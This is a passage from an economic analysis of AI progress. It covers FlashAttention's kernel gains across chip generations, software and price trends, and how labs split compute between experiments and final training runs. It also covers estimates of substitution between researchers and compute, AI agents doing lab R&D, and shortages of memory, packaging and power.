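FlashAttention was 5.7 times as fast as the standard method, even though it did 13 percent more arithmetic. The standard method moved 40.3 GB of data, which takes 20 to 27 milliseconds at the A100's memory speed, or roughly half to two thirds of that method's running time.

Chip designers deserve some credit for this gain. Dao and colleagues proved that the amount of data moved is inversely proportional to the size of the fast memory, so a chip with half as much fast memory would move about twice as much data.

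The gain for a whole training run was smaller and depended on the comparison. With FlashAttention, GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with widely used software. The model BERT-large trained only 15 percent faster than the record in MLPerf, a series of industry speed tests. MLPerf competitors had already tuned their code, and BERT-large was trained on shorter texts, for which attention takes less of the time.

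### New chips, new versions

FlashAttention has needed a new version for each recent generation of Nvidia chips.

| Version | Chip | Main change | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | A100 | Computes attention in blocks | 2 to 3 times standard PyTorch |
| 2 (2023) | A100 | Divides the work better across the chip | About 2 times version 1 |
| 3 (2024) | H100 | Overlaps arithmetic with data movement, adds 8-bit numbers | 1.5 to 2 times version 2 |
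| 4 (2026) | B200 | Works around slow exponentials and on-chip memory | Up to 1.3 times cuDNN and 2.7 times Triton |

The figure for version 1 comes from the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), and version 2's comes from Latent Space's *FlashAttention 2*. The speed-ups can't be multiplied together because they were measured on different chips and against different rival programs. Version 3 is the clearest example of how much a chip's speed depends on its code. According to its developers, version 2 reached only 35 percent of an H100's rated speed, while version 3 reached up to 75 percent.

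*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) addresses an imbalance in the B200. The chip multiplies matrices about twice as fast as the H100 but is no faster at computing exponentials, which softmax needs for every score. In each clock cycle, one section of the chip can do 8,192 matrix operations but only 16 exponentials. For a typical block of scores, each kind of work takes 1,024 cycles. On an H100, the matrix work would take 2,048 cycles, so the exponentials were less of a problem.

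Zadouri and colleagues moved some of the exponentials to other circuits, which approximate them with a polynomial. A cubic is accurate enough, because rounding the result to 16 bits causes a much bigger error than the approximation. They also skipped unnecessary rescaling and reduced traffic to on-chip memory. Version 4 reached up to 1,613 trillion operations a second, or 71 percent of the B200's rated speed. Nvidia has since doubled the speed of exponentials in its B300 and GB300 chips, which should make part of this work unnecessary.

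Companies now do much of the work that began in a university laboratory. The team behind version 4 included people at Princeton, Georgia Tech, Meta, Nvidia and two smaller firms, and released the code for free. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, September 2026) presented a version from Meta and Colfax Research that was 7.3 percent faster on average across 24 tests. It was 1.5 percent slower on the forward step of causal attention, the kind language models use, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones.

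### How much software adds

Epoch AI estimates that utilisation rises about 1.1-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.0 to 1.2, so it may not have risen at all. Rising utilisation could account for anywhere from 0 to 12 percent of the growth in training compute. Utilisation also cannot exceed 100 percent, so a developer that starts at 40 percent can gain at most a factor of 2.5, which would take just under ten years at 1.1-fold a year.

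These figures measure growth, but much of the work on software goes into preventing a decline. If a new chip has twice the peak speed and programmers keep utilisation at 40 percent, all the growth is attributed to the chip. Yet with the old code, utilisation might have fallen to 20 percent, cancelling out the improvement. Software's log share would be zero, even though performance without the new code would be 50 percent lower.

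Gains can be larger in serving, where new models sometimes run very badly at first. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) reports that AMD's MI355X chip produced 192 tokens a second running the model Qwen3.5 in February 2026 and 3,660 in May. The 19-fold gain came from three changes to a free serving program. Wing, an investment firm, chose a striking case. A gain that large from so few changes suggests that the original code had a serious fault, so this case is a poor guide to the normal rate of progress.

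Public speed tests rarely isolate the effect of software, because companies tend to change the chip and the code together. In the MLPerf Inference 6.0 results, AMD's MI355X ran Llama 2 70B 3.1 times as fast as its MI325X, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference*, but better code may explain part of the difference. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) write in *InferenceMAX™* that new hardware brings a jump in performance about once a year, while software adds gains continuously in between. Repeated tests of the same model on the same chip would show how large the software gains are.

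### What rated speed leaves out

Arithmetic capacity alone is also a misleading measure of the hardware for running finished models. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an Epoch AI analysis from November 2026, Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. According to the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the comparison covers chips sold up to the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and the 90 percent interval for the growth in agent capacity is 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold.

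Li estimated how many requests each chip could serve at once when an agent already has 262,000 tokens of context and adds about 1,000 more. The chip must keep all that context in memory and read it repeatedly, so memory size, memory speed and the links between chips matter as well as arithmetic speed. By this estimate, one Nvidia GB300 can serve as many requests as eight H200s, a far bigger advantage than it has in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300, made up 50 percent of computing capacity in mid-2026 but 73 percent of agent capacity.

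The gap between 4.6-fold and 2.6-fold therefore comes mostly from hardware improvements not captured by a count of operations, especially in memory, chip-to-chip links and support for low-precision numbers. On a log scale, growth in 8-bit computing accounts for 63 percent of the growth in agent capacity, and other changes account for the remaining 37 percent. Some of the credit for that 37 percent should go to the companies that make memory and networking equipment.

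Li's figures describe what the chips could do with good software. In a check with the model Kimi K3, GB300s achieved about half the predicted throughput. The growth is also likely to slow, since the next generation, Vera Rubin, is expected to improve on the GB300 by only about 2.2-fold per chip.

### Why the same performance costs less

Prices offer another way to estimate how much software contributes. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculated what it cost to run models on several tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The researchers multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price, then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. Their main results exclude models that an earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

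To separate out the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues compared all models with open-weight models, which any company can download and host. Hosts compete to run the same model, so their prices should stay close to their costs. The researchers then divided the price trend for open-weight models by the improvement in hardware per dollar and attributed the rest to algorithms. The table shows the yearly factors for science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and competition mathematics (AIME), with log shares calculated from them.

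| Source of the fall in price | Science | Log share | Mathematics | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.15-fold | 9% | 2.49-fold | 37% |
| Hardware | 1.43-fold | 21% | 1.43-fold | 15% |
| Everything else | 3.22-fold | 70% | 3.28-fold | 48% |
| Total | 5.3-fold | 100% | 11.7-fold | 100% |

The remainder of about threefold a year looks consistent across the two tests, but each estimate is imprecise. The 90 percent intervals run from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold for science and from 1.4-fold to 7.9-fold for mathematics. The choice of models affects the estimate even more. With all open-weight models included, the price of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than hardware improved and would mean that algorithms got worse. Gundlach and colleagues reply that many developers have goals other than a low price on these tests, such as fast answers. That is reasonable,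 but restricting the sample to the best models also favours a high estimate.

The hardware figure contains a small mistake. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar improves about 30 percent a year, a 1.3-fold gain, but Gundlach and colleagues treat this as a 30 percent fall in cost, which is a 1.43-fold gain. Using 1.3 would raise the remainder to about 3.5-fold.

Even a precise remainder wouldn't show how much is due to tools. Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress broadly enough to include better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs, and any improvement in serving software gets counted as algorithmic progress too. If a test costs a dollar to run, a kernel that doubles a chip's throughput could cut the price to 50 cents, and so could a new model that gets the same score with half the arithmetic. The two would look identical in the price data. The savings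 often depend on each other. For example, a mixture-of-experts model is cheap to run only if the software can send each token to the right chips without much delay.

Companies' pricing also makes it harder to tell software savings from model improvements. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of a company changing the token price of an existing proprietary model. If better software makes such a model cheaper to serve, the company keeps the saving until it releases another model, and the lower price then looks like an improvement in the model. Tracking what hosts charge for one open-weight model on one type of chip would separate the two much better.

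Some of the remainder may come from hardware. The study adjusts for hardware using computing per dollar, but Li's results suggest that chips can improve much faster at serving models than at arithmetic. The correction for this would probably be smaller for GPQA-Diamond and AIME, whose questions are short, than for Li's agents.

### Can developers do without shared tools?

Large developers can replace many of these tools. Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, which don't use CUDA, and Meta improved on the best public attention code within months. Replacing a tool takes skilled engineers, but a developer that spends billions of dollars on chips can easily justify hiring them for a gain of a few percent. Such a company may lose little in the long run by doing without a particular library.

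AI is starting to reduce the effort this work takes. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and test changes to code, had sped up an important kernel used to train Gemini by 23 percent. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent, which implies that the kernel had taken up about 5 percent of it. AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention by up to 32.5 percent. *AVO* (2026) applies AI agents to attention kernels for Blackwell chips, and *CAKE* combines agents with compilers. These examples concern how fast code runs, not whether AI agents can do research more broadly.

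Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. If she is right, measures of utilisation and price can't capture this effect of tools, because nobody can measure the progress that neglected ideas would have brought.

The history of attention partly supports her argument. Before FlashAttention, researchers had proposed many approximate methods that needed far less arithmetic. Dao and colleagues note that many were no faster in practice, because they didn't account for the time needed to move data, and few people adopted them. PyTorch gave researchers little control over memory, so fixing the problem meant writing CUDA code. FlashAttention then made exact attention fast enough to compete with the approximations, which probably strengthened the position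 of the standard Transformer. But Dao and colleagues also used their method to speed up one approximation by a further two to four times, so better tools can help rival ideas too.

The Transformer's success also fits this argument. An LSTM has to process a text one token after another, while a Transformer can process all the tokens in parallel during training, mostly through the large matrix multiplications that GPUs do best. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the two experimentally by the number of operations they needed, so its results leave out any advantage the Transformer has in utilisation, which depends on the chips and libraries as much as on the design.

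Mixture-of-experts models are a partial counterexample. Sending tokens between experts creates extra communication and makes it hard to keep every chip equally busy, but developers adopted the design because it saved enough arithmetic to justify new software. An idea that has already shown promise can evidently succeed even if it fits existing tools poorly.

The two views are compatible, because they apply at different stages. A large developer has the resources to write custom code for a method that works, but the inventor of a new method usually has to show that it works with whatever tools are already available. Shared tools therefore probably influence which ideas developers discover more than how well they use the ones they know. Easier programming should weaken that influence. Zadouri and colleagues wrote version 4 in a Python-based language that compiles 20 to 30 times faster than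 the usual approach, partly so that researchers could try new kinds of attention without expert knowledge of C++. AI-written kernels could help even more if researchers use them to test unfamiliar designs, but much of the effort so far has gone into speeding up attention, which already had the best code.

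## Researchers and experimental compute inside the labs

Better methods seem to be the part of AI progress most clearly due to developers, but researchers need chips to find out which methods work. Labs spend far more on computing for that search than on training the models they release. A lab's ideas would depend less on its suppliers if more researchers could make up for fewer chips, but the most direct study of this question produced two opposite answers.

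### How labs divide their spending

Researchers' pay once made up about a third of the cost of a frontier model, according to a 2024 study by Ben Cottier and colleagues cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Hardware and energy made up most of the rest.

Newer figures cover whole companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), which reproduces Epoch's figures, puts spending on all computing, including what Anthropic used to serve customers, at $6.8 billion, or 70 percent of the total. The remaining $2.9 billion includes staff and other expenses, which Epoch could not separate. If it had all gone to staff, they would account for 41 percent of combined spending on staff and training, so their true share is lower. Epoch's breakdown has no separate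 category for energy because developers that rent chips pay for electricity through the rental price.

Only a minority of the computing that labs use for research and development (R&D) goes into the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, studied OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. To estimate the cost of a final training run, they divided its FLOP by the chips' probable speed to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

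| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. R&D compute made up 58 percent of Z.ai's total spending in the first half of 2025, so final training runs were probably only about 7 percent of the total.

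These shares are rough. Excluding the Hailuo models, whose training cost is especially uncertain, lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2 percent. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

A developer behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what has worked for the leaders. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this idea but Z.ai's share doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that MiniMax and Z.ai both still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so knowledge from the leaders has not replaced their own testing.

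### What the elasticity of substitution measures

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. For example, if wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute and a lab responds by using 2 percent more compute per researcher, σ is 2. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, the lab needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis.

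A constant-elasticity production function assumes that σ is the same however much of each input the lab has:

research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is the number of researchers and γ is the weight on compute. Doubling both inputs always doubles research effort. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose the weights are equal, and compute, researchers and research effort all start at 1. The table shows research effort when one input changes and the other stays fixed.

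| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times the researchers | One tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.11 |

At an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between researchers and chips, a lab can raise its research effort substantially by hiring. At 0.1, the first tenfold increase in researchers raises research effort by 8 percent and the next adds almost nothing, because the new researchers have no chips to test their ideas on. The last column shows how much research effort would fall if the lab lost 90 percent of its chips, before it adapted by hiring. The drop is 54 percent at 2.58 and 89 percent at 0.1.

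### Opposite results from the same four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the mix of researchers and research compute that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each lab chose the cheapest mix for the work it wanted to do. Under that assumption, σ is the slope of the line when compute per employee is plotted against the ratio of wages to the price of compute, both on logarithmic scales.

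Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the data company PitchBook and chip rental prices from Epoch AI. Wages came from financial statements where those existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. No lab publishes a history of its research compute, so they assumed research compute was one third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

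Their first equation gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. Their second allowed for the possibility that experiments must grow with frontier models, because a test on a small model may reveal little about one a thousand times larger. It therefore uses the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which depends on research compute divided by training compute. This gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ near zero would make researchers and frontier experiments almost perfect complements.

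An invented example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages, and labs respond by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. Compute per researcher has risen by two factors of ten and its relative price has fallen by one, so σ is 2. Now suppose that a frontier training run has also grown 100-fold. Each frontier-scale experiment then costs ten times as much relative to wages, but the number each researcher can run hasn't changed, so σ is 0.

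In both versions, labs spend a growing share of their money on compute. If compute is getting cheaper, the growing share means that labs are choosing it over researchers, whereas if experiments are getting more expensive, it means that labs cannot do without them. The disagreement is over whether researchers need a certain number of operations or a certain number of experiments near the frontier.

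Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because they set research compute at a fixed third of training compute, which in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why the equation accounts for 98 percent of the variation. Whitfill and Wu note that adding training compute should not have changed the estimate if the first equation were right. The change is weaker evidence against the first equation than it seems, because training compute was already built into the quantity they were trying to explain.

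The one-third figure also looks very different from Denain and Wu's finding that about 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to work other than final runs. The press report may have counted many experiments as training. An error in the ratio would affect σ only if it changed over the decade, because an error that is the same every year changes only the constant in the equation. There is no public record of how the ratio changed.

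More precise data from these four labs might not be enough. The regressions use only 27 observations, and the years the paper lists for each lab add up to 25. Over that decade compute got cheaper, wages rose and models grew, mostly at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change a lab was responding to. Causation could also run the other way, since labs' own hiring helps push up researchers' wages.

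An experiment would be more informative. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### The compute behind published innovations

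Another approach is to look at how much compute particular discoveries took. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training improvements used in DeepSeek-V3 or Meta's Llama 3. For each one, he added up the operations in the experiments reported in the original paper and noted the combined speed of the chips.

| Innovation | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion FLOP a second) |
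|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016), which splits words into fragments | 9.0 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO (2020), which spreads the memory needed for training across chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

These amounts are tiny by current standards. One H100 running at 40 percent of its maximum speed could repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper in just over a day. A quarter of the innovations took almost no operations to develop, because they change how chips carry out a calculation without changing the result. Their inventors didn't have to train a whole model, but some inventors needed many chips at once.

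Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap on compute. A cap at either the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 or eight H100s would have blocked about half of the innovations. He concluded that compute caps would not by themselves dramatically slow algorithmic progress.

The true effect of a cap could be larger or smaller than this. Researchers would adapt by running smaller experiments or using their chips for longer, so a cap would block fewer innovations than the count suggests. But the published experiments leave out failed ideas and many of the later checks that a method still works in large models. OpenAI's spending suggests that this unpublished work takes a lot of computing. The list also excludes post-training and anything closed labs have kept secret.

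Barnett counts all innovations equally, although a few matter far more than the rest. The Transformer accounts for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, and it would have fit easily within the eight-chip cap. But its advantage is large only at large scale. If a cap had applied to training as well as research, the inventors could have found the method but would have gained little from it.

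Among innovations that needed significant compute, the number of operations used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. Computing per dollar grew only 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues, the median such innovation will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap near that level could start to slow progress.

This growth rate offers a rough test of Whitfill and Wu's two equations. In the first, the compute needed for research does not rise with the size of frontier models, and in the second, it rises in proportion. Epoch AI found that compute for the largest training runs grew 4.2-fold a year. On a log scale, the compute behind new methods grew about two thirds as fast, which falls between the two assumptions. However, Barnett measured the compute researchers used, and they may have used more simply because they had more.

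### Whether research could speed itself up

A lab can estimate the effect of a small change in staff or compute from its budget, without knowing the elasticity of substitution, σ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that if a lab minimises its costs, an input's share of those costs equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the lab adds 1 percent more of that input. If staff account for a third of the research budget, 10 percent more staff adds about 3 percent to research effort, whether staff and compute are substitutes or complements. The value of σ determines how quickly that benefit shrinks if the lab keeps adding staff but not compute.

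This matters because AI could greatly increase the supply of research labour without any increase in chips for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists several other inputs that could then hold back progress, including data, training compute and human judgement. According to the paper, for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or staff, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, must speed up research by 15 percent.

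The paper compares this with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. The benefit was close to zero in early 2025, and the company's models had gained 16 points since then, so a fourfold increase works out to 9 percent per point, compounded. Even this generous figure is below the threshold, though according to the paper the benefit per point is probably rising.

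*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* argues against treating research labour as a single quantity, because that would imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. For progress to keep accelerating with fixed chips and staff, AI must take over more of the tasks, or the remaining human tasks will limit the pace. Each chip must also do more work on the tasks that AI already performs, because the lab has to spread the same chips over more tasks as AI takes them on.

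The second condition, which is harder to meet, is that each doubling of cumulative research input at least doubles the work that agents get from a given amount of compute. The paper's central estimate is 1.07 doublings of work per doubling of input, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49 percent of its simulations, but according to the paper, the data are too poor to treat that figure as a probability.

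The model leaves out compute for experiments, and this omission may determine its result. It measures research input by the number of staff, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. If staff were only a third of the input and compute growing threefold a year were the rest, the central estimate would fall from 1.07 to 0.90, which is too low for progress to keep accelerating. This adjustment is rough, but if experiments are a strong complement to research labour, the simulations are too optimistic about acceleration with fixed chips.

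### When research labour runs on chips

All these calculations depend on separating researchers from compute, which has started to become harder as AI does more of the research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* explains that Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

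Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions in September. Research has probably not sped up nearly that much, since the engineers' own estimate earlier in the year was a factor of four.

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computing a day on coding agents, and the top tenth more than $7,000, according to OpenAI (2026). Over 250 working days, the median figure comes to more than $150,000, which is comparable to a salary. Agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, whereas before June their total running time had been less than the time people worked.

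Epoch AI found in October that this spending had recently been doubling about every month. It plateaued in early summer, then rose steeply from late July. Willison (2026) guesses that the rise began when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The dollar figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, so they probably overstate what the computing cost OpenAI.

Agents need chips that a lab could otherwise use for experiments, so the elasticity of substitution matters here too. Suppose agents give a lab 100 times as much research labour but take a tenth of its experimental compute. With the production function above, research effort would rise about 35-fold if σ is 2.58 but fall by 3 percent if σ is 0.1.

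OpenAI's behaviour is some evidence against a value as low as 0.1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the share of OpenAI's research compute going to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, which the company would probably not have allowed if it thought extra labour was almost useless. But the starting share may have been tiny, and OpenAI's total compute was growing quickly, so it could add agents without cutting back on experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

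Agents also make cost shares a worse guide to who contributed what. If a lab uses agents for work it would once have hired people to do, spending moves from salaries to compute, and the chip suppliers' apparent share rises. But the agents' abilities come from a model that the lab's own researchers developed using an earlier generation of chips.

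## Shortages of memory, packaging and power

Since 2023, developers have often had the money for more AI chips than suppliers could make. Advanced packaging ran short first, the memory shortage became severe in 2025 and 2026, and a lack of electricity may soon limit how many chips developers can use. The harm from a shortage depends more on how well buyers can manage with less of the missing part than on the part's price.

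### Packaging

TSMC, which does nearly all advanced packaging, doesn't publish its capacity, but Epoch AI collected outside estimates of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* gives a reported 130,000 for the end of 2026. By these figures, capacity grew about ninefold in three years, but it was still too small. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called it "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

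TSMC can add packaging capacity fairly quickly. The machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. Prices have also risen less than for memory. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a rise that TSMC had not confirmed by late October 2026. Testing is a second problem. Nvidia's Blackwell chips take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and Rubin chips could take up to seven times as long, according to the same article.

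The shortage may ease in 2027. The research firm DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to need about 180,000 wafers a month that year, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. TSMC reportedly aims to reach 227,000. If it gets there steadily from 130,000, it will average about 178,500 for the year, close to the expected demand, although DIGITIMES's forecast may already allow for what TSMC can supply.

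### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked DRAM chips, the type of chip that phones, computers and servers use as working memory. Asia Business Daily (2025) reported that SK Hynix, the largest HBM supplier, told investors in October 2025 that its HBM had been sold out since 2023. A year later, SK Hynix put demand at about twice the available supply, and Samsung had already sold its entire 2027 output of HBM4, the newest generation, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026).

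The shortage spread because HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same factories. HBM4 needs about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary DRAM, according to Kim in *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*. A factory that makes one more gigabyte of HBM4 therefore makes roughly three fewer gigabytes of ordinary DRAM.

The contract price of DRAM rose from $3.75 in January 2025 to $19.50 in November, according to The Korea Herald's *Memory supercycle builds as HBM demand lifts Samsung, SK hynix earnings*. It rose by about 80 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 40 percent in the third, and was predicted to rise by 20 percent in the fourth, according to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*. Together, those three increases would triple the price. DRAM industry revenue was $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026,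 according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, up from about $41 billion a year earlier. Output can't have grown nearly that fast, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices.

New memory plants take years to build. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reports that one $13 billion SK Hynix plant is due to start only in 2030. SK Hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030; a year earlier, it expected the shortage to last until 2027. The company benefits from this forecast because customers who believe it sign long contracts. Still, contracts already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. It describes its output as effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes deals still under discussion, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*.

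The market researcher TrendForce expects the shortage to end earlier. In November 2026 it predicted that ordinary DRAM prices would level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from early 2028, as 聯合新聞網's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* reports. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expected the leading makers to supply 30 to 50 percent less DRAM for two or three quarters, but TrendForce found that shipments were still growing. A shortage through 2027 is likely because construction is slow. Whether it lasts until 2030 depends on demand, which SK Hynix can't predict much better than anyone else.

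### Power

A data centre can use only as much power as the local grid can deliver, and new American power plants wait about five years to connect. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, pays generators in advance to be available when needed. In the December 2025 auction for these commitments, PJM fell 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target for the year starting in June 2027. The price hit the cap of about $333 per megawatt per day, compared with about $29 for the year that started in June 2024.

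Developers can easily afford to pay more for electricity. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates a gross margin of about 80 percent, which implies that the chip sells for around $32,000. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, running it for a year costs about $1,050. Even twice that would be a small price for keeping the chip in use. Getting power quickly is harder, which is why xAI installed gas turbines at its first Memphis data centre instead of waiting for enough grid power.

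By the end of 2026, limits on power had become a reason to doubt forecasts for memory. TrendForce warned that these limits and more cautious American policy could change how many data centres companies build in 2028, and companies don't need memory for servers they can't power.

### Hulten's theorem and when it fails

In 1978, the economist Charles Hulten published a theorem on how a small change in one industry affects a whole economy. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) explains the theorem with oil. If oil sales equal 2 percent of GDP and oil producers become 1 percent less efficient, GDP falls by 0.02 percent. The theorem assumes perfect competition, in which buyers adjust their purchases until the last dollar spent on each input adds the same value. Losing a dollar's worth of any input then reduces output by about a dollar, however essential that input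 is.

Suppose memory is 15 percent of an accelerator's cost and the supply of memory falls by 20 percent. The theorem predicts that accelerator output will fall by 15 percent of 20 percent, or 3 percent. But if each accelerator needs a fixed amount of memory, output will fall by the full 20 percent, because the leftover processors are worth nothing without memory.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. The table uses the constant-elasticity production function from the previous section, with memory at 15 percent of cost and the supply of everything else unchanged.

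| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if memory falls 20% | Output lost if memory falls 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Hulten's theorem | 3% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.6% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 7.2% | 38% |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 20% | 50% |

The theorem is tolerably accurate for a 20 percent cut in memory supply, unless buyers have almost no way to use less memory. It is very inaccurate for a large cut in an input that other inputs can't easily replace.

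When the supply of an input falls and buyers cannot easily do without it, its price rises by more than its quantity falls, so its share of cost goes up. In the table's fourth row, a 20 percent cut would raise memory's share from 15 to 57 percent, and each further cut would do much more damage than the first. Oil sales rose in the same way, from 2 percent of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8 percent in 1980, so by then a shock of the same size did four times as much harm. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) found that accounting for such effects almost triples the estimated damage from the 1970s oil shocks.

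Memory's share of AI spending is rising too. KB Securities, a brokerage cited by Kim, puts it at 14 percent of AI infrastructure investment in 2025, 40 percent in 2026 and a forecast 57 percent in 2027. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) gives 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 and 68 percent for 2027. The increase suggests that memory is a strong complement, but part of the increase comes from newer chips carrying more memory rather than from scarcity. A B200 has 192 gigabytes, compared with 80 for an H100.

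KB expects total investment to rise 60 percent in 2027. By its figures, about 85 percent of the increase would go to memory, much of it to cover higher prices. Spending would then grow much faster than computing power.

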